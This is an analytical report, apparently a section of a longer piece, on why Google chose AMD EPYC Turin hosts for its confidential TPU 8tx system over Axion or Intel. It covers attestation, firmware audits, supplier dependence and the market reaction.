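Google probably loses little energy efficiency by using EPYC instead of Axion. Google has claimed that Axion is up to 60% more energy-efficient than x86 processors, and Tom's Hardware repeats the figure. Suppose Axion hosts used 10% of a TPU server's power. At the full 60%, x86 hosts would need 1.6 times as much energy for the same work, which would raise the server's total consumption by 6%. The real difference is likely to be smaller, because Google first made the claim about six months before AMD launched Turin. A bank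 or hospital would be unlikely to reject a confidential system over a few percent more electricity, but Google would not accept the extra cost without a reason.

The switch to EPYC also returns Google to x86 processors, which it used as TPU hosts before Axion, according to ServeTheHome's chip conference report *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Google introduced the Arm hosts in the eighth generation, with one Axion for every two TPUs in the 8i.

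The switch to EPYC was easier because Google's engineers had connected TPUs to x86 hosts for years. They could adapt their existing drivers and startup software to the eighth-generation chip instead of writing new ones.

### Google's confidential machines all use AMD or Intel

TechRadar's main clue is Google's list of supported Confidential VMs, which contains no Axion machines. The September 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* confirms this, with five AMD entries and four Intel ones. The table combines this list with launch dates from Google Cloud's *Confidential VM* (2026), the service's release notes. TDX is Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP.

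| Machine type | Host processor | Protection | Accelerator | Generally available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2D | AMD, 3rd Gen EPYC | SEV or SEV-SNP | None | June 2022; SEV-SNP June 2024 |
| C2D | AMD, 3rd Gen EPYC | SEV | None | June 2022 |
| C3D | AMD, 4th Gen EPYC | SEV | None | September 2024 |
| C4D | AMD, 5th Gen EPYC | SEV | None | June 2025 |
| G4 | AMD, 5th Gen EPYC | SEV | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | August 2026 |
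| C3 (two entries) | Intel Sapphire Rapids | TDX | None | September 2024; with local storage September 2026 |
| A3 High | Intel Sapphire Rapids | TDX | Nvidia H100 | July 2025 |
| C4 | Intel Granite Rapids | TDX | None | Preview since July 2026 |

The G4 is the system most similar to TPU 8tx, and Google released it three months before announcing the 8tx. By then Google had been running confidential VMs on Turin for more than a year.

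According to TechRadar, AMD also says that SEV underlies several other Google services, including Confidential GKE and Confidential Space. Confidential GKE runs customers' applications in containers, and Confidential Space lets several organisations analyse combined data without showing it to each other. A host with SEV lets Google reuse much of the software behind these services, including operating systems that can start in a confidential VM and programs that check attestation reports.

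Such software needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of AMD's attestation reports on Google's SEV-SNP machines. Google Cloud warned customers that their programs for checking these reports might stop working, and told users of its open-source tool to update it. With an Axion-based system, Google would have had to write equivalent tools and learn to avoid such failures on a new platform.

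But Google Cloud offers SEV-SNP only on 3rd Gen EPYC processors, in 12 of its data-centre zones. On its Turin machines, it offers only plain SEV. TPU 8tx needs the stronger SEV-SNP to keep data private from Google, so Google probably has to introduce it on Turin.

Google's confidential GPU machines also have only one GPU each, and customers cannot combine them into clusters. A large model on TPU 8tx would have to run on many hosts at once, so Google still has to build the connection to the TPU and the checks for whole groups of chips. Choosing EPYC spared it the additional work of creating confidential VMs on Axion.

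The list alone does not show whether Google could have done that work. Axion might have suitable circuits that Google has never switched on.

### Axion's cores lack Arm's confidential hardware

Arm announced its own design for confidential VMs, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in 2021. Arm calls these VMs realms. The hypervisor can give a realm memory and processor time but cannot read its data.

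CCA divides the machine into four "worlds": one for ordinary software, including the hypervisor, one for realms, one for older security functions and one for the most trusted firmware. A table records which world each block of memory belongs to. The processor checks this table on every memory access and blocks the hypervisor from reading memory in the realm world.

A small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor, rather than this table, separates realms from one another by controlling which memory each can reach. A customer of a CCA system would therefore have to check the monitor's version as well as the processor's. AMD does more of the separation between VMs in hardware, because its table of page owners records which VM owns each page.

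The processor needs special circuits for all this, which Arm calls the Realm Management Extension. Axion uses Arm's Neoverse V2 core, which follows version 9.0 of Arm's architecture, according to The Next Platform. The V2 does not have the extension, which Arm added to this line of server cores with the next model, the V3. Nvidia's Grace processor also uses the V2, and Nvidia extended its confidential computing to the CPU only with Grace's successor, Vera.

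It is unclear which Axion processor the TPU 8t and 8i hosts use, because Google's descriptions call it only "Axion", a name that also covers the processors in its newer N4A machines. If the TPU hosts contain a newer core, they might have some of the necessary circuits. But Google Cloud does not offer confidential VMs on N4A machines either, so any such hardware is not yet part of a product.

Even a processor with the basic extension would not be enough, because the host also has to give an approved TPU access to a realm's memory. Arm defined the functions for this in a later addition to CCA. AMD has offered its counterpart, Trusted I/O, since Turin, according to an AMD article about Google Cloud.

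Google could have protected an Axion host with software instead. It developed pKVM, a small hypervisor for Android phones that keeps a virtual machine's memory out of reach of the phone's main operating system. A server version might stop most administrators from reading a hospital's records, but Google could hardly describe that protection as hardware-enforced. The hospital would have to trust a hypervisor that Google writes and installs, and SEV-SNP is designed to remove the need for that trust.

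To use its own CPU, Google would therefore have needed a new one. Designing, manufacturing and testing a new server processor takes years, which conflicts with Google's approach to the November systems. Google says it can build specialised systems from existing parts "in a matter of months rather than years", according to Tom's Hardware.

### Google's reviews of AMD's firmware

According to TechRadar, AMD said in its announcement that Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware in AMD's security processor in depth. A flaw in this firmware can undermine all the other protections.

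The best-known review dates from May 2022. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, did it with Google Cloud's security staff. They examined the security processor in 3rd Gen EPYC, concentrating on SEV. AMD gave them production processors and the firmware's source code, so they could test attacks on the hardware as well as read the code. They found 19 problems, including incorrect use of cryptography and memory errors in the firmware, and AMD fixed them.

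The review gave Google knowledge that few of AMD's customers have. Its engineers had read the code, knew where AMD tended to make mistakes and had seen how the company handled reports. Google's researchers continued to work on AMD processors after the review and found the EntrySign flaw.

The 2022 review is weaker evidence for the safety of TPU 8tx. It covered a processor two generations older than Turin and predated AMD's Trusted I/O functions, which would connect the TPU. Google may have examined these functions since, but AMD's statement does not give the scope, dates or findings of the reviews it mentions.

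TechRadar argues that confidential computing earns its credibility through years of attacks, and that Google's audited chain of trust runs through x86. Google Cloud reported three firmware vulnerabilities affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in August 2024, one of them high-risk, and another SEV-SNP vulnerability in April 2026. A new Axion design would have had fewer known vulnerabilities, but mainly because nobody outside Google would have had time to attack it. A cautious customer such as a bank would probably prefer the processor that has already had many flaws found and fixed.

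In April 2023, Google also published a nine-month review of Intel's TDX that found ten security problems. The audit history is therefore a reason to choose an established x86 processor over a new Axion, but it does little to explain why Google preferred AMD to Intel.

### An AMD-protected service that already used TPUs

Google had combined AMD's protection with TPUs a year before it announced TPU 8tx. In November 2025, it introduced Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs. The Hacker News reported at the time that the service relied on an AMD-based trusted execution environment, a protected area that encrypts memory and isolates it from the host.

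It is unclear whether these AMD processors were the TPUs' hosts or sat in separate servers that prepared the requests. If they were the hosts, Google had already built something close to TPU 8tx for its own use. If not, it still had experience passing private data from an AMD-protected program to a TPU. Either way, its engineers had worked on many of the same problems, such as deciding which machines may exchange keys and keeping administrators out.

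The companies claim that TPU 8tx is the first confidential cloud TPU system. Private AI Compute protects data on TPUs too, but it processes requests from users of Google's products, and a hospital could not rent it to run its own model. Its protection on the TPU side also relied partly on software restrictions, such as the lack of shell access.

The claim is therefore accurate if it means the first TPU system with this protection that customers can rent, but misleading if it means that nobody had processed private data on protected TPU infrastructure before. The earlier service suggests continuity in Google's choice of host, because Google also used AMD when it needed such protection for its own users, about a year after it had started renting out Axion machines.

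### A root of trust outside Google

A customer who wants protection from Google may not want Google to make every part of that protection. With a confidential Axion, Google would control the CPU, the TPU, the hypervisor and probably the keys that certify both chips, so an attestation report would rest on Google's word alone. With EPYC, AMD signs the host's attestation report, so Google alone cannot pass off an unprotected server as a protected one.

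This could matter to a foreign government worried that American authorities might pressure Google, though AMD is also an American company. It could also help when Google places TPUs in other companies' buildings, because AMD's certificates work the same way wherever the server is.

Unlike the missing circuits, AMD's independence from Google would still be a reason to use EPYC if Google built an Axion with CCA. But its value is limited, because Google presumably still certifies the TPU, where most of the model's computation runs. Customers also accept protection provided by a single company in other cases. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, uses Apple's own chips and software throughout, and Apple tries to earn trust by publishing its software for inspection. Neither Google nor AMD has cited independence as a reason for the choice, so it is only a plausible benefit.

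### How much x86 compatibility matters

AMD cites x86 compatibility in a brochure for Google Cloud customers. It says that moving between x86 machines usually requires no software changes, unlike moving to a different architecture such as Arm.

Suppose the hospital has an old x86 program that converts laboratory results into a format its AI model can read. The supplier went out of business, and the hospital doesn't have the source code. On an EPYC host, the program could run in the same confidential VM as the software that serves the model. On an Arm host, the hospital would have to emulate an x86 processor, which is slower, or run the program on a second confidential machine and send the results over an encrypted connection.

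That is a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle, because the main programs for running AI models already work on Arm hosts. Vahdat lists PyTorch, JAX, vLLM and SGLang among the software that TPU 8t and 8i support. A customer who starts with these programs and writes the rest in Python may hardly notice the difference.

Google's other decisions also suggest that compatibility was not the main reason. If Google had thought Arm would seriously deter customers, it would probably have kept x86 hosts for TPU 8i, which many more companies are likely to use, but it moved both April systems to Axion. Compatibility could still help sell TPU 8tx, because regulated organisations may have more old software than the average AI company, but it doesn't explain why Google would choose AMD over Intel.

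### Why Google did not choose Intel

Google already sells Intel's TDX in several forms. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced that TDX was generally available in Confidential Space, so Intel can support at least one of the services that AMD mentions.

Google Cloud made its confidential machine with an Intel host and an Nvidia H100 generally available in July 2025, a year before the G4, which has an AMD host. If Google had simply wanted the host with the longest record of use with a confidential accelerator, it would have picked Intel.

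Google began testing confidential VMs on AMD's EPYC in July 2020, more than three and a half years before it began testing them on Intel's TDX in March 2024. However, those first AMD machines used plain SEV, and Google didn't start testing SEV-SNP until January 2024. If the comparison is limited to protection against a malicious operator, AMD's lead is only two months.

The difference is clearer for recent processors. Google's confidential machines with Turin became generally available in June 2025. Its TDX machines with Granite Rapids, Intel's newer generation, reached only the preview stage at the end of July 2026. Google usually offers previews for testing before it considers a product ready for general use. For a system due in 2027, Turin was the safer choice among the newer processors. Google could also have used the older Sapphire Rapids, but Intel launched that processor in early 2023.

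How each processor connects to the TPU may also have mattered. Intel's counterpart to AMD's Trusted I/O is TDX Connect. Google has not said whether it tested both or which worked better. AMD's technology could have been a few months ahead, and that could have decided the choice without appearing in public documents.

Security flaws do not clearly favour either AMD or Intel. Google Cloud reported vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in February and August 2026. The TEE.fail attack, which stole Intel's attestation keys, favours AMD, but the researchers published it in October 2025, when Google may already have chosen its host.

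Google could also have chosen EPYC because of price, supply or its wider dealings with AMD. The public evidence explains the choice of x86 over Axion much better than the choice of AMD over Intel.

### Turin instead of Venice

Turin was two years old when Google announced TPU 8tx. AMD's newer Venice processors use a more advanced 2-nanometre manufacturing process and the faster PCIe Gen6 link. TechRadar, summarising an article by ServeTheHome, gives two reasons Google did not use Venice.

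The first is the 8t chip's PCIe Gen5 interface. A Venice host would connect to the chip no faster than a Turin host would. Venice's faster link could still help with network cards and storage, but only if Google also replaced those with Gen6 versions.

The second is Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027. Qualification means testing a server under heavy use, checking how it behaves when parts fail and approving its firmware before customers use it. A confidential system needs further tests, because a fault that would only slow an ordinary server might expose data. Google had already done much of this work for Turin in its C4D and G4 machines.

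Trusted I/O would explain why Google did not use an even older EPYC. The 4th generation also has PCIe Gen5 and supports SEV-SNP, and Google has offered confidential VMs on it since 2024, but it lacks Trusted I/O. If TPU 8tx uses Trusted I/O, Turin is the oldest EPYC that supports it, and a newer one would add little for the TPU.

Turin is a familiar processor, but its age is a drawback for Google. AMD does not plan to fix Turin's weakness to TEE.fail, and later generations may resist such attacks better.

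Five weeks before Google's announcement, *OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC 'Turin' CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen the same EPYC generation for Jalapeño, its own AI accelerator. OpenAI's vice-president for hardware called the choice "pragmatic" and described Nvidia's standalone Vera, an Arm-based processor, as "a little bit behind" in maturity.

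The comparison with OpenAI supports the view that maturity can matter more than having the newest processor. OpenAI also decided against an Arm processor, and it had no server CPU of its own to protect. But Google may have had different reasons. It considered Axion mature enough to host two of its four TPU systems, but lacked a mature way to run confidential VMs on it. Roach does not mention confidentiality as a reason for OpenAI's decision.

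### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by how much they probably contributed, and shows which of Google's three decisions each one can explain.

| Rank | Explanation | EPYC over Axion | AMD over Intel | Turin over Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Axion lacks confidential hardware | Strong | None | None |
| 2 | Existing security software and the 2027 schedule | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
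| 3 | Years of audits and attacks | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| 4 | A root of trust outside Google | Moderate | None | None |
| 5 | x86 software compatibility | Weak | None | None |
| 6 | Faster host | Weak | Unknown | Weak |

Missing hardware ranks first because it would have ruled out Axion regardless of its other qualities. Existing software and the schedule rank a close second. They explain more of the decisions, but Google could have overcome them with enough time and money. The TPU's PCIe Gen5 link doesn't have its own row because it only removes a reason to wait for Venice.

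The lower ranks are less certain, since companies rarely publish the arguments they rejected. Google's choice of host for its next confidential TPU could help settle the order. If Google builds an Axion with CCA and uses it as the host, the switch to AMD was mainly a way to reach the market sooner. If Google keeps AMD despite having such a chip, customers' wish for an outside root of trust, or for x86 software, should probably rank higher.

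## What the choice means for Google and AMD

Google had used EPYC processors for years before choosing them for TPU 8tx, including for confidential computing. Its first Confidential VMs ran on 2nd Gen EPYC in 2020. In May 2022, it extended them to 3rd Gen processors in two types of machine, N2D for general work and C2D for heavier computation. According to AMD, customers could turn on the protection with one click and without changing their code. TechRadar's *Google Cloud taps AMD to bring confidential computing to VMs* reports that Google worked with AMD's engineers to keep the memory encryption from slowing programs down.

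Google adopted 5th Gen EPYC, the processor generation used in TPU 8tx, for the C4D and H4D machines that AMD (2025) announced in April 2025. C4D is for everyday work such as serving websites, while H4D, which has 192 cores, is for large simulations such as weather forecasts. AMD's *Driving the Future of Cloud Performance* (2025) reports that Google offered C4D only seven months after the processor's launch, and that C4D is on average 56% faster than Google's Intel-based C4 machines, with 67% more performance per dollar. AMD chose the tests, but if the results are roughly right, Google had good commercial reasons to keep buying EPYC.

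Google was also already using EPYC processors to host AI accelerators. In June 2025, ServeTheHome's *Google has New NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 8-GPU Instances* described machines with two EPYC Turin processors and eight Nvidia GPUs. Google later offered confidential computing on the same type of GPU in its G4 machines.

In TPU 8tx, an AMD processor hosts Google's own accelerator, and the accelerator's security depends on it. AMD processors may have hosted TPUs before, since Google used x86 hosts before Axion and some of them were probably AMD's. Google can replace an ordinary host with any processor that is fast enough, but the EPYC in TPU 8tx also signs the host's attestation report, so if Google replaced it, customers would have to change their attestation checks.

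### What AMD gains

AMD says more than ten hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and leading AI labs use EPYC as a host processor. *AMD extends Epyc across AI infrastructure* (Peddie, 2026) reports that their systems contain AMD's own Instinct accelerators, Nvidia's processors or custom chips. The figure is a poor guide to sales, because a lab with one small cluster counts as much as a company with a hundred thousand servers.

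Google is an especially useful customer for AMD to have on that list because it has its own server CPU, Axion. Google was already using Axion in two other TPU systems but still bought AMD processors for this one. AMD can cite that decision when it negotiates with Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own Arm server processors.

AMD expects hosts to become a large business. In slides from July, AMD (2026) forecast that the market for data-centre CPUs would grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030. It divided that market into three segments, which are general-purpose servers, servers for AI agents and "AI Host". AMD has an obvious interest in a high forecast, but it can earn money from hosts even when a customer buys another company's accelerator, because every accelerator needs a host.

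AMD has 46% of server CPU revenue, up from 8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Server processor market* (2026). The main threat to its sales of host CPUs is that accelerator makers increasingly supply their own, as Nvidia does with Grace and Vera and Google does with Axion. TPU 8tx shows that AMD can win back some of these systems if it offers something the in-house processor lacks.

The direct revenue from TPU 8tx is probably modest. Google and AMD have not disclosed the size of the order, the price or whether AMD is the only host supplier for the system. As an illustration, assume that Google builds 100,000 TPU 8tx chips and pays $8,000 for each EPYC. With one host processor for every two TPUs, the ratio in TPU 8i, the order would be worth:

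50,000 processors × $8,000 = $400 million

AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the whole order would equal about 2.4% of that. Google would have to build around a million TPU 8tx chips before the order made a large difference to AMD, and it is aiming them at a narrower group of customers than its other TPUs.

AMD also takes on some risk. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SEV-SNP, and the next one could affect a product that Google advertises mainly for its security. AMD could also lose the business after one generation if Google builds an Axion with the confidential computing hardware that current versions lack.

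### What Google depends on

Google gets confidential computing on its TPU years earlier than if it had designed a new CPU for the purpose, but it relies on AMD for work it cannot do itself.

The clearest example is a security fix. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in the TPU's firmware, Google's engineers can write, sign and install a fix. But AMD's security processor accepts only firmware that AMD has signed, so Google has to wait for AMD to fix a flaw there, even if Google's own engineers found it and know how to solve it. Meanwhile, the developer who licenses a model to the hospital has to choose between releasing keys to vulnerable servers and interrupting the hospital's service.

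AMD would have to provide such fixes for as long as Google runs the system. If Google launches TPU 8tx in 2027 and keeps each machine for six years, it will retire the first ones in 2033, nine years after Turin came out. Neither company has announced how long AMD will support these hosts.

Google also depends on AMD to protect AMD's signing keys. If someone stole the root key, customers could no longer distinguish a real EPYC from an imitation, and Google could not repair the damage. A failure of AMD's certificate service would be much less serious. Customers can keep copies of certificates they have already downloaded, so they would mainly have trouble checking servers they had not used before.

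This dependence matters more when TPUs run outside Google's sites. TechRadar argues that AMD's role there is larger than the niche position of TPU 8tx suggests, because attestation allows a model's owner to use hardware that somebody else operates. Google may also have less control over when those machines are updated. A bank, for example, might allow changes to its servers only on certain weekends, which would delay the installation of AMD's fix.

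Peddie advises buyers to ask about key ownership, firmware policy and recovery procedures. For TPU 8tx, they would need answers from both Google and AMD. For example, Google could promise to install a fix within a week of receiving it, but only AMD can promise how soon it will deliver one.

Supply is a more ordinary risk. An analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks* says AMD's management expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 "despite supply constraints". If AMD cannot deliver enough processors, Google could have finished TPUs and nothing to host them. To use Axion or an Intel processor instead, Google would first have to adapt the security design and test it again.

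Google has some leverage over AMD. It buys EPYC processors for many kinds of cloud machines, so AMD would risk losing far more than the TPU 8tx order if it responded slowly to a flaw. Google's security researchers also know AMD's firmware well enough to notice a poor fix.

### Selling hosts to a competitor

AMD's Instinct accelerators compete with TPUs for many of the same customers. AMD's largest Instinct system, Helios, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 18 EPYC processors from the newer Venice generation. The company's *AAI 2026* (2026) claims that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than "the leading competitive solution", without naming that product in the comparison.

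OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are among the companies choosing Helios, according to IT-Online. AMD announced that Anthropic, which also uses Google's TPUs, has agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. The largest buyers are willing to use both companies' accelerators, so a sale for one is not always a loss for the other.

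AMD would still much rather sell Instinct. Assume that a GPU costs $30,000 and a host processor $8,000, and that a customer needs 72 accelerators:

| Customer's choice | What AMD sells | AMD's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Helios | 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs | $2.3 million |
| TPU 8tx | 36 CPUs | $0.29 million |
| TPU 8t or 8i | Nothing | $0 |

At these assumed prices, AMD earns about eight times as much from Helios as from TPU 8tx. But if a customer has already decided on TPUs, AMD earns money only if they choose the 8tx. AMD therefore gains when confidential computing leads customers to choose the 8tx over Google's Axion-based systems, but loses when they would otherwise have bought Instinct.

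Google has a similar conflict, because its payments for EPYC help fund a company that competes with it for accelerator customers. Such conflicts are common in the chip industry, and Google already has one with Nvidia, whose GPUs it rents out alongside its own TPUs. AMD and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also do business outside data centres. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, recently chose AMD's embedded processors for its vehicles, according to AMD's *All News*.

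Google has to trust AMD to some extent, because a host supplier must know roughly when a system will launch and what it needs from the processor. AMD could use that information to plan its own accelerators. But the host and the TPU communicate over standard PCIe, which limits what AMD learns because it doesn't need to know how the TPU does its arithmetic.

### Google's other chip suppliers

AMD is one of several chip companies that Google works with, and its part in the TPU programme is still small. Axion remains the host for TPU 8t and 8i.

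Broadcom has helped Google develop TPUs since 2015. It was the only design partner until December 2025, when the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined the programme, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom is responsible for the training chip and MediaTek for the inference chip, according to Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer* (2026). TPU 8tx uses the training chip's silicon, so Broadcom probably contributed more to its accelerator than AMD did.

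Intel supplies processors for several of Google's cloud machines, including confidential ones, and may soon package TPUs too. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes an arrangement for 2028. Packaging joins a processor to its HBM. TSMC has sold all its capacity for this work through 2027, and James calls Intel's EMIB technology the only credible second source. If the report is right, Intel could package far more TPUs than AMD's processors will host in the first years of TPU 8tx.

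| Company | What it provides to Google | Part in TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | CPUs for cloud machines | Host processor |
| Broadcom | TPU design work | Probably helped design the accelerator |
| MediaTek | TPU design work | None known |
| TSMC | TPU manufacturing | Makes the accelerator |
| Intel | CPUs for cloud machines; reportedly TPU packaging in 2028 | None known |
| Nvidia | GPUs for cloud machines | None known |
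| Arm | The core design in Axion | None known |

Using several suppliers gives Google alternatives when one raises its prices or runs short. It also makes an exclusive arrangement with AMD unlikely, except perhaps for this one system. Gibson describes an "expanded collaboration", which could mean anything from a large multi-year contract to a single batch of processors.

### AMD's share price on 9 November

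Associated Press' *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026) reports that AMD's shares rose 13.3% on the day of the announcement. That added nearly $100 billion to the company's market value. Other news explains the rise better than investor enthusiasm about TPU 8tx does.

The S&P 500 gained 2.3% that day as oil prices fell. Many AI-related shares recovered from heavy losses the week before, when investors feared that Democratic victories in the US midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The Associated Press does not mention TPU 8tx in its account of the rally.

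AMD's shares may also have risen because Rick Schafer, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, had upgraded them from the equivalent of "hold" to "buy". Kiplinger credits the rise to this upgrade alone. Phillips (2026), in *Lisa Su Called the Market 'Short-Sighted' as AMD Crashed 17%*, names both the upgrade and the Google deal, and adds that Nvidia had a bad day because its board was investigating its chief executive. FinancialContent's *Why AMD (AMD) stock is up today* (2026) makes the strongest case for the Google deal as the cause, listing TPU 8tx first among its reasons when the shares were up 8% that morning.

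Comparing AMD's shares with those of other chip companies helps separate these causes. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, rose about 7%, according to *道指涨超1100点，芯片股光通信大反攻AMD大涨超13%* (樊, 2026). That was about half of AMD's gain. The other six percentage points or so were worth roughly $45 billion, more than 100 times the $400 million order in the earlier example. Investors might have hoped that the deal would lead to larger ones, but it is hard to justify $45 billion that way.

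The upgrade concerned AMD's whole business. EconoTimes' *Oppenheimer Upgrades AMD to Outperform, Sets $600 Price Target* (2026) reports that Schafer set a price target of $600, about 34% above the previous close, and forecast that data-centre revenue would grow 135% in 2027. Kiplinger gives the growth forecast as 185%, but Phillips also gives 135%, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

AMD's shares move so much that one day's move is weak evidence. They had fallen 17% on the Thursday before the announcement and risen 11% on the Friday. By 27 November they were at $418.68, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026). That was about 7% below their price just before the announcement.

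### The rumour about a jointly designed TPU

In August 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told clients about "market chatter" that Google was working with AMD on a v10-generation TPU, which might have CPU cores in the same package as the accelerator. Tom's Hardware reported on the note, and TechRadar returned to it after the TPU 8tx announcement. The current TPUs are the eighth generation, so a v10 chip would probably arrive around 2028 if Google keeps releasing one generation a year.

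The idea is technically plausible. AMD's Instinct MI300A already combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package, and AMD has long designed custom processors for Sony's and Microsoft's game consoles. In a confidential TPU, a shared package could let the host and the accelerator exchange data much faster than over PCIe and leave no exposed link between them for a technician to probe.

TPU 8tx instead has its EPYC processors in separate sockets, so Google can buy them as finished products, as a PC maker does. If the processor and accelerator shared a package, engineers from both companies would have to agree on the connections, power supply and cooling long before production. TechRadar notes that the November announcements describe no role for AMD in designing the accelerator.

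TechRadar nevertheless thinks that TPU 8tx makes future cooperation more credible. That is reasonable, since the two companies are learning to make their security systems work together, which a joint chip would also require. But the rumour may have started with TPU 8tx itself. Suppliers may have heard in the summer that Google and AMD were working on a TPU system, and the details could have changed as the story spread. The specific mention of v10 counts against this explanation, but only slightly, because the source is market chatter.

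AMD did not announce a joint TPU in any of the more than 20 items it published between the TPU 8tx announcement and early December. Those items included a preview of Amazon machines with 6th Gen EPYC processors and Microsoft's tests of Helios. AMD would probably keep such a project secret at this stage, so its silence is only weak evidence against the rumour.
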